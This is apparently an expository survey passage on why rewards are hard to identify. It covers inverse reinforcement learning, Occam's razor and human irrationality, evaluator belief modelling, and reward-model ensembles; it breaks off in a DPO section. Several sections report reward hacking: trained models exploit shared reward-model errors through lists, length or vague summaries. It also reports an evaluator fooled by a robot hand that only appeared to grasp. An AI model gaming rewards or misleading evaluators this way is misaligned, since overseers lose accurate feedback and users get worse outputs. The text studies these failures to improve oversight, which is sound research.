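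With unlimited data, two different discount factors also make the reward identifiable in the original two-button world. With limited data, the size of the difference matters. If one demonstrator has γ = 0.5 and the other γ = g, the calculation that recovers the difference in value between A and B divides by 1 − 2g. This multiplies any error in the measured choice frequencies by 1.25 when g = 0.9 and by 50 when g = 0.51. In the second case, different rewards would fit a real dataset almost equally well, and a penalty or a prior would again largely determine which one is chosen. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little they amplify errors.

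The theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both settings, but a driver may care less about punctuality on holiday than on a weekday. The equations may then have no solution, which would at least show the engineer that an assumption is wrong. With noisy data, however, small inconsistencies appear even when the reward is the same, so it can be hard to tell a changed goal from a sampling error.

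## Can a preference for simple explanations reveal what a person wants?

The methods for choosing a reward all started from a model of how the demonstrator plans. Nobody has an accurate model of how people plan, because people forget things, look only a few steps ahead and make systematic errors. An engineer who doesn't know the patterns in those errors has to use the same behaviour to infer both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, is one way to choose among the possible explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that this rule is not enough, even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

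### Any reward can explain any behaviour

In their framework, an explanation of a policy π is a reward R paired with a planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π, because one planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Watching the demonstrator in a second environment doesn't help here, although it could separate R1 from R2 in the two-button world. The observer already knows the whole policy, and nothing limits how oddly the planner may behave in each environment.

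Suppose Maria plays chess with her brother every Sunday and nearly always loses, usually because she takes a piece he left as bait. One explanation is that she wants to win but looks only one move ahead. Another is that she wants to lose but picks the moves that a one-move-ahead player with the opposite goal would pick. If p is the one-move-ahead planner, the reversed planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R) for any goal R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). The two explanations therefore predict the same move in every position, though the second sounds perverse. An assistant would warn Maria about the bait if it accepted the first explanation, and help her lose sooner if it accepted the second.

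An assistant that can't tell which reward is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them, but there is a limit to how well this can work. A policy's regret is the best possible return minus the return it gets. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the assistant could force either, a policy that averages 0.2 has a regret of 0.8 if Maria wants to win and 1.2 if she wants to lose. The two regrets add up to 2 for any policy, so one of them is always at least 1.

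For any reward R, a policy's regrets under R and −R likewise add up to the difference between the best and worst returns under R. Applying this to the reward with the widest difference gives the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann use. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. This worst-case bound does not depend on how likely each reward is, so an assistant with good reason to think that people rarely want to lose can expect to do much better.

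### Why useless explanations are short

Learners usually avoid results like these by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but reveal nothing useful about what the person wants. The pairs for Maria are listed here, after the two readings already given.

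| Planner | Reward | What an assistant with this reward would do in her place |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Play to win |
| The reverse of that planner | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | Play to lose |
| Indifferent: makes Maria's moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move Maria would make, 0 for others | Copy Maria |
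| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move Maria would make, 0 for others | Avoid Maria's moves |

The degenerate pairs are short because a program can build them from the simplest pair that fits. It takes a few extra instructions to compute Maria's policy by running that pair's planner on its reward, and a few more to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The greedy pair, for instance, needs a search over actions and a test of whether each action is the one Maria would take. No degenerate pair is therefore much longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both planner and reward adds even less, since it takes only two minus signs.

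How much "a few instructions" adds depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these constructions adds more than c to the length of the shortest program. For such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs lie within c of the minimum and that (−p, −R) lies within c of (p, R). The claim that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c is convincing but unproven. Someone could also design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The choice of language therefore acts as a regularizer, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

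Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy pairs can run that fast too if the planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward. They also consider requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three pairs in the table but not mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in some positions and greedy in the rest.

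### Is the right explanation longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the razor would choose a degenerate pair also depends on the right pair being longer. By the right pair they mean one that matches human judgements about what is rational. They conjecture that it is longer, for three reasons. First, human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so the right pair seems to contain information that the policy doesn't. Third, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

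One objection is that the right pair could still be the shortest. Perhaps the shortest program that produces Maria's behaviour works by running a planner on a reward. Each degenerate pair would then contain that program plus a few instructions, and would be slightly longer. Small differences matter because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability under the usual simplicity prior. A pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable.

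On this view, the three reasons are irrelevant. The right pair may be complex, but so is the policy. The pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every program that generates the policy, because many different programs could generate it. And the long search for a simple method shows only that the problem is hard.

A broader form of the objection is that the argument would also rule out discovering the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they too could give degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting state with the law "these events happen". That explanation fits every observation but gives absurd answers about what would have happened under different conditions. If Occam's razor can still find the laws of physics, perhaps it can find what Maria wants.

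I don't think the comparison with physics holds up well. Physicists see the same laws act on many starting conditions, which is strong evidence for how to separate the laws from the conditions. An observer of Maria sees only one policy, which her planner produced for one reward, and never sees what the planner would do with a different reward. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict every experiment and would have few questions left to answer, but an observer who could predict Maria perfectly would still have to decide which of her moves were mistakes.

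The defenders' best answer is that the right pair determines how far each of Maria's moves falls short of what she wants, while the degenerate pairs make this shortfall zero everywhere or the same at every step. A program for the right pair must therefore generate both her moves and her mistakes, so it is longer than a program for her moves alone, unless the shortest program for her moves already uses her wants to produce them. Whether human brains work that way is an open empirical question. They may have no single component that deserves the name "reward", and people would then have to decide which parts of the mechanism to count as wants and which as flaws.

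The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because most languages have a command for the minimum that is as short as the one for the maximum. A planner that seeks the lowest score, where a loss scores 1, therefore takes as many symbols as a planner that seeks the highest score, where a win scores 1. If one is shorter, that is due to a detail of the language, not anything about Maria. Physics also has reversals, such as swapping the names of positive and negative charge, but they are harmless because they change no prediction. Here the reversal determines whether the assistant helps Maria win or lose. So even if the conjecture about the right pair is false, the reversed pair is enough to support the claim that Occam's razor is insufficient.

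Simplicity still helps in everyday cases. Suppose a man gives little to charity, only in public, and to causes that achieve nothing. He may want to help the poor and have a separate reason for each of these habits, or he may want to look generous. The second explanation is simpler and probably right. But the comparison assumes that he is fairly good at getting what he wants, and his behaviour alone can't establish that.

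Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Asking Maria doesn't avoid them, because her answer is also behaviour, and a reversed planner would produce the same words. Observing her internal reasoning might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player calls a bet either because she wants the money and thinks her cards will win, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing and takes his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. The steps of her reasoning would distinguish the two, but only for an observer who knows what the symbols in it stand for.

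### Assuming a model of behaviour

Engineers usually assume that the person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximizer of causal entropy. These are strong normative assumptions, and none is quite true of people. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

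Suppose a person with reward R* behaves according to a process g, but the engineer assumes a process f. With unlimited data, the algorithm returns some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), so R_H would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true. The error is tolerable if every such R_H has the same optimal policies as R*. A stricter test requires every such R_H to rank all policies as R* does.

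*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the full list of errors that each model tolerates. The optimality model tolerates none, while the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies from anyone who sometimes tries every action and picks the best ones most often. On the stricter test, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong noise level. For example, if the engineer assumes that a person is twice as consistent as they are, every inferred difference in value is half as large, but no ranking changes.

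These guarantees require the engineer to know the discount factor and the effects of each action. The two-button world shows what can happen when the discount factor is wrong. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has reward R1 and γ = 0.51, while the engineer assumes 0.5. A reward of 1.02 for each step that begins in B then fits the behaviour exactly, and so does that reward plus any potential shaping computed with γ = 0.5. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 200, the shaping doesn't change the best plan for an agent with γ = 0.5, but for an agent with γ = 0.51 it leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2 on every step that ends in B. That penalty outweighs the 1.02, so the second agent stays in A for ever.

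Skalse and Abate prove a general version, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. If actions affect what happens next, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 when the discount factor is wrong, however small the error. The same is true of errors in the assumed effects of actions. An error in the discount factor is realistic because all three models use a constant one, while behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

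*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors, though it does not always do so. In the two-button example, the harmful reward contains values near 200, so a cap on rewards would exclude it. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state would also exclude it, leaving the harmless 1.02.

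A similar caveat applies to small errors in the observed behaviour. Under the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can turn the inferred reward into nearly its opposite. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between the options. Someone who presses "move" in A 50.1% of the time slightly prefers B, while someone who presses it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers A. The two are hard to tell apart even with 250,000 observations, which leave a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Skalse and Abate expect such near-indifference to be unlikely. They also cite experiments in which a more accurate behavioural model reduced the error in the inferred reward, so improving the model seems worthwhile even without a worst-case guarantee.

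### Modelling what an evaluator believes

Similar trouble arises when people judge an AI system's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. In one early experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. An engineer who knew about the mistake could then reward the hand for grasping the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

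They describe behaviour by a list of features and assume that the evaluator attaches a fixed weight wᵢ to each. If bᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature i is present, and fᵢ is how strongly it is actually present, then

evaluator's score = Σ wᵢbᵢ, and true value = Σ wᵢfᵢ.

If the engineer knows the evaluator's beliefs and the actual features, the evaluator's scores narrow down the possible weights. Two sets of weights tie if they give the same score to everything the evaluator sees. The tie is harmless if they also assign the same true value to everything the AI could do.

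Lang and Forré give the example of a code reviewer who cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer scores four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. Since the reviewer never believes that a vulnerability is present, the scores don't constrain the weight given to vulnerabilities. A reward function that favors vulnerable code therefore fits the feedback perfectly, and more scores of the same kind would not rule it out.

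Scoring one more piece of code, with a vulnerability the reviewer does notice, resolves the ambiguity. Suppose valid code is worth 4 and a vulnerability −10. The reviewer gives the new piece −6 and the piece with the missed vulnerability 4. The engineer can work out the weight of −10 from these scores and correct the 4 to −6, even though the reviewer never notices the mistake. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of the feature lists the reviewer believed they saw.

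All of this assumes the engineer knows the reviewer's beliefs, which can't be inferred from the scores alone. A score of 4 for vulnerable code could come from a reviewer who missed the problem or from one who saw it and didn't mind. This is the planner-reward problem with beliefs in place of the planner.

Lang and Forré relax the assumption somewhat. The engineer's belief model need not be the true one, as long as it can reproduce every combination of scores and true values that the true one allows. A broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, the inferred values are correct. To build such a model, they suggest taking the features from a large pretrained network's internal activity. They would then imitate the evaluator's beliefs by prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this imitation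 step the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it. They leave the choice among any remaining candidates to future work, which might use prior knowledge of what human values are like. Using that knowledge would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

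## Why do reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree, and does an ensemble help?

Developers of language models usually take people's judgements more or less at face value, fitting a reward model to comparisons and using its scores to choose responses or to train the language model. Refitting on the same comparisons with a new random seed gives a reward model that is about as accurate but scores many new responses differently. A common remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores.

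### A free constant for every prompt

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine the scores for each prompt x only up to an additive constant C(x). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that practitioners therefore either impose a normalization or interpret the scores only relative to each other. The constant never changes which response a single reward model picks, but it can change which response an ensemble picks.

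Suppose model 1 scores response a at 2 and response b at 0, while model 2 scores them at 1 and 2. A cautious engineer who picks the response with the highest minimum score picks a, whose minimum is 1, over b, whose minimum is 0. If we subtract 10 from both of model 2's scores, it still predicts that people choose b over a about 73% of the time, but the minimums become −9 for a and −8 for b, so the engineer picks b. In both cases a's mean score is 0.5 higher than b's, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores changes both means equally.

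If the constants are far apart, the minimum simply copies the ranking of the model with the lowest constant, and the median of three models copies the one in the middle. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove this freedom by adding a regularizer to the loss for each comparison:

η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the response people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and η is a small number (0.01 in their experiments). If a prompt has one comparison and the gap between the scores is d, the term pulls the scores towards d/2 and −d/2. If it has several, the term pulls the average score of the compared responses towards zero. A score of zero then means "about as good as the responses people happened to compare on this prompt". A prompt with dreadful candidates gets the same zero as a prompt with excellent ones.

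An engineer could instead give a reference response a score of zero, much as economists do with their anchor action. The table applies several conventions to the two models.

| Convention | Model 1 (a, b) | Model 2 (a, b) | Lowest score (a, b) | Minimum picks | Mean picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original scores | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | a | a |
| None, model 2 shifted by −10 | 2, 0 | −9, −8 | −9, −8 | b | a |
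| The two scores sum to zero | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −1 | a | a |
| Response a scores zero | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | a | a |
| Response b scores zero | 2, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | b | a |

The conventions in the last three rows all remove the freedom, but they don't all lead to the same pick, so an engineer who uses the minimum has to choose a convention as well as a rule.

The regularizer also changes the differences between scores, though only weakly with η at 0.01. If people compare a with b and b with c, both sums can be zero only when a and c have equal scores, so the regularizer pulls those two scores together even if people clearly prefer one of them. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't have this tie, so they don't need the regularizer to break it.

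### Twenty-five models with nearly equal accuracy

Reward models still disagree after the constants are fixed. To measure how much, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times, changing only the random seed. The seed determined each copy's starting weights and which part of the text corpus it saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

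The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But they often disagreed in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same response only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on model size and which of these two tasks they were scoring. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

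Different picks don't matter much if several candidates are equally good, so the scores that other models give the chosen response also matter. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, picking the best of 64 candidates raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 on the model used to pick. The same picks averaged 2.63 on other models with the same pretraining seed and 2.35 on models with a different one. The gain on the different-seed models was therefore about 76% of the gain on the model used to pick, and this share is almost the same for every number of candidates n from 2 to 64. The gap between the two gains still grows, from 0.15 at n = 2 to 0.53 at n = 64, because the total gain grows.

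This is underspecification, and it got worse during reinforcement learning on the scores. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the reward models' rankings of its outputs differed more, especially between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

### What the base model contributes

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that their ensemble performed poorly because its members, all built on one pretrained network, were too similar. They fine-tuned every member from that network, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the sample of comparisons. To measure errors exactly, they generated artificial labels from another reward model and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error never exceeded 0.36. Using disagreement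 to choose which human comparisons to learn from worked no better than choosing at random. The experiment with 25 models supports their explanation, since it varied the pretraining seed separately from the fine-tuning seed.

Developers rarely pretrain a network several times to vary the seed, but they do choose between existing base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. They scored every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. An earlier study found the same split in two public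 reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. In that pair, the Llama-based model's top answers were variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model's were variants of "Love".

Prompt constants can't explain this, because the analysis uses only the ranking of answers to the same question. It also doesn't look like an exact tie, since more comparisons reduced the difference. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A public pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a large gap, but their developers had used a regularizer that preserves the base model's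 ability to generate text. That regularizer may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

A plausible reason for the slow convergence is that few comparisons in an ordinary dataset bear on whether freedom is better than love. Where the comparisons provide little evidence, the reward model's answer comes from the base model, which the developer may have picked for its speed or licence. However, one-word answers are an unusual test, and the size of the effect on full-length responses is less clear.

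### Four ways to combine the scores

An engineer with several reward models needs a rule for combining their scores into one. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. Each rule treats disagreement differently, as the following made-up scores from five models show.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus deviation | Minimum |
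|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: four high scores, one very low | 4, 4, 3, 3, −3 | 2.2 | 3 | −0.4 | −3 |
| q: all moderate | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| r: one very high score | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

The mean picks r, the median picks p, and the other two rules pick q. The mean makes sense if each model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, because the noise tends to cancel. But one extreme score can decide the outcome, and a model whose score gaps are twice as large has twice the influence. The median ignores extreme scores, which helps if a model is occasionally badly wrong but hurts if the model giving −3 is the only one whose score reflects a dangerous error. Under the minimum, a low enough score from any one model can rule out a response.

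Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes disagreement in either direction, so a high score from one model can lower the combined score. The combined score for r is −0.6, which is below every individual score. If the first model had scored r at 1 instead of 9, the combined score would have been 1.

In the experiments, the rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, the researchers picked the best of 64 candidates and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the pick to an ordinary output. The average rate for a single reward model was 85.3%. Using the mean score of five models raised the rate to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and 90.0% when each had a different one. The minimum was the worst rule for the ensemble with different seeds, but it still reached 88.3%. The cautious rules did slightly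 better than the mean at the smallest size, where individual models are less reliable.

Reinforcement learning optimizes against the reward model more strongly than best-of-n does, because it can move the language model much further from its original outputs. The next table shows results for the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, again scored by the larger reward model. The setting λ controls how strongly training discourages departures from the starting model.

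| λ | Average single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Both ensembles use the mean. As λ falls, the language model can optimize the reward more freely, and at some point the score from the larger reward model starts to drop. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward instead of improving. It began later with an ensemble than with a single reward model, and latest with the ensemble that used different pretraining seeds, but it happened with all three. The table may understate reward hacking, since the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons. The researchers saw more of it when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge.

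### When every member makes the same mistake

Averaging an ensemble removes only the errors that its members don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in style that went far beyond the training data, and found several that all members of the ensemble rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few specifics contains little that can be wrong.

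These failures have somewhat different causes. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, so the models learned a real tendency. The comparisons don't determine whether a summary of twice the usual length is even better, but all the members extended the tendency far past the lengths that people had compared. The lists are more puzzling, because a simple count gives no sign that people liked them. For the news summaries, part of the problem was that the objective rewarded only consistency with the article, so even a perfect model of consistency could have favoured short, vague summaries. Retraining with another seed would not reveal that kind of fault, just as it would not for the skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks.

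The obvious next step is to use members from different model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this on school-level maths problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. This average is fairly cautious, since a single model that gives "Yes" a probability near zero lowers it sharply. Training was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble was not fully independent of the solutions it scored, but the other three were frozen and didn't prevent the decline.

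### Moving less where the models disagree

Instead of folding disagreement into the score, an engineer can use it to decide how far training may move the language model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, propose maximizing, over responses y to prompts x, the sum of

R(x, y) − σ²(x, y) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where R is the average score of the ensemble, σ² is the variance of its members' scores, π is the language model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The second part makes it costly to raise the probability of a response, and the cost is higher when the reward models disagree about that response.

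When ten reward models trained on about 50,000 comparisons scored the same response, the variance of their scores had a median above 3 on each of four benchmark sets. Constants that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt could account for this variance, but they cancel in the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected response. The variance of that difference was also substantial, so the models differed in their preferences.

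The ten models were less independent than the paper's wording suggests. Banerjee and colleagues partly trained one reward model, froze its body, and trained ten final layers on top of it for half a pass through the data, so all ten use the same internal features. With so little training, some of their disagreement may be left over from random starting weights, as when gradient descent started from (1, −1) in the two-weight example. This variance can be large without reflecting most of the differences that come from pretraining.

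The training results are still encouraging. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with the new objective and 80 with the usual one, and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. The average scores were similar, at 0.34 and 0.31. But the new objective reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, and the variance between copies from 0.076 to 0.012.

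The usual objective has the same form with σ² replaced by 1. If the variances during training were typically above 3, as on the benchmarks, the new objective also discouraged movement more strongly overall. Some of the added safety may therefore come from moving less everywhere, and a comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty would separate the two effects. The risk was also lower in six further experiments with other language models. In those experiments, a language model gave each response a range of scores, training drew a score at random from the range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The errors in the reward averaged out to zero by construction, so these experiments could not reveal an error that pushes every score in the same direction.

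### A spread for every response

A single reward model can also estimate uncertainty by predicting two numbers for each response, a mean r and a spread s. This Gaussian reward model treats a response's quality as a draw from a normal distribution, and predicts that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The spread is meant to capture how much people's judgements of a response vary, which is different from disagreement between reward models.

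*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot identify the means r and spreads s. The model's predictions stay the same if we add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and spreads by the same positive number. For example, if the means are 1 for A and 0 for B and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer A. It makes the same prediction if the means are 2 and 0 and both spreads are 2.

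Both changes leave the ranking of responses to a single prompt the same, even if a cautious engineer ranks them by r − ks for some positive k, because they shift and rescale every response's score in the same way. The changes do matter if the engineer compares spreads across prompts or weighs the score against a penalty of fixed strength during training. Since people compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt can have its own shift and scale, so a spread of 2 on one prompt need not mean more disagreement than a spread of 1 on another.

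Having few responses per prompt creates a worse ambiguity. Spreads of 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B also predict 76%, as do 0.2 for A and 1.4 for B, because the prediction depends on the spreads only through the sum of their squares. Ranking by r − s favors B in the first case (−0.2 against −0.4 for A) and A in the second (0.8 against −1.4 for B). If each prompt is treated separately, people would have to compare at least four responses in every possible pair to produce as many preference rates as unknowns. In practice, a neural network shares what it learns across prompts, so its inductive bias determines what the comparisons leave open.

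Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. If it passes the first only 69% of the time and the second pass rate stays at 50%, then z₁ = 0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. The thresholds set the same zero point and unit for all prompts, and the labels for single responses determine which response in a pair has the larger spread.

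Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues made them from the scores of another reward model or of DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at chosen quantiles of those scores. The unit of quality therefore comes from another model's scores and a choice of quantile. The theory assumes that a response passes a threshold with some probability, but here each response gets one fixed label from one score. The learned spread may therefore reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict as well as how much people disagree.

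On one dataset, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model, 73.2% for a Gaussian model without the labels, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. Identifiability can't directly explain this gain, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean, and shifting or rescaling the means doesn't change that. A likelier cause is that the labels carry information about quality from a strong outside model, which the other methods didn't receive. The labels did weaken the strong correlation between mean and spread that the plain Gaussian model had learned. Cautiously ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution also led to better picks, which suggests that the spread contains useful information.

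### Shared error and separate error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the errors of an ensemble's reward models are unbiased, training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the ideal reward. If the models share errors, reward hacking persists. The practical question is whether an engineer can tell from the scores which case applies.

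Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, answer it by splitting each model's error on a response into a part c that all J models share and a part u of its own. Assume these parts are independent, that the separate parts are equally large on average, and that prompt constants have been removed. Then

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J,

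where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. The shared part appears only in the first line. Consider an ensemble of five with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Its disagreement is 0.08 and its error variance is 1.02. Another ensemble of five, with no shared error and Var(u) = 2, has a disagreement of 1.6 and an error variance of only 0.4. An engineer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would choose the worse one. If the engineer forgets to remove the prompt constants, disagreement also includes the differences between them, which have no bearing on which response is best.

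No analysis of the scores alone can recover the error that the reward models share. Suppose five reward models all give an extra point to answers in list form. Their scores would be exactly the same if lists really were worth an extra point and the models had made no error. Afrin and Shihab prove that any quantity can be moved from the shared error into the true quality without changing a single score. Both explanations therefore fit the scores equally well, and adding more reward models or scored responses won't distinguish them.

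The shared error c matters more when the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. If errors are normally distributed with variance v, the largest error among K independent candidates grows roughly as √(2v log K). Adding ensemble members can reduce v only as far as Var(c), but the largest error keeps growing with K. This is consistent with results in reinforcement learning, where an ensemble delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

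Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on real models. They had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school-level maths problems, and tried every combination of five reward models as judges. On the 120 test problems, the mean of all five selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate data. That difference could be sampling error, as could the differences between the mean and four more elaborate rules for combining scores. The five together did beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, a small but statistically clear advantage. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble failed on most of the problems where it could have picked a correct answer. Afrin and Shihab caution that they tested only one task and one weak generator, and no models of frontier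 size.

In another of their experiments, four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. If all four are equally accurate, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This estimate requires an outside measure of quality, and they used another reward model as that measure. Any noise in it shifts every judge's estimated error by the same amount, just as an error shared by all the judges would, so the true number of effective judges could be higher than 1.5.

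Two outside measures would solve this problem if their errors were independent. For maths problems, a program can check the answers, which gives one nearly exact measure. For open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as candidate measures, and the models' scores had a rank correlation of −0.21.

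## What is left open when a model is trained directly on preferences or examples?

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses. A popular method is direct preference optimization (DPO) (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). DPO avoids disagreements between reward models, but the comparisons still don't determine how much probability the trained model should give to responses that nobody rated.

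### From rewards to probabilities

DPO starts from the goal of the older two-stage method, which is to maximize

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference model, usually the same model before preference training. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model. For each prompt, KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the policy produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

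For any reward r, exactly one policy is best:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

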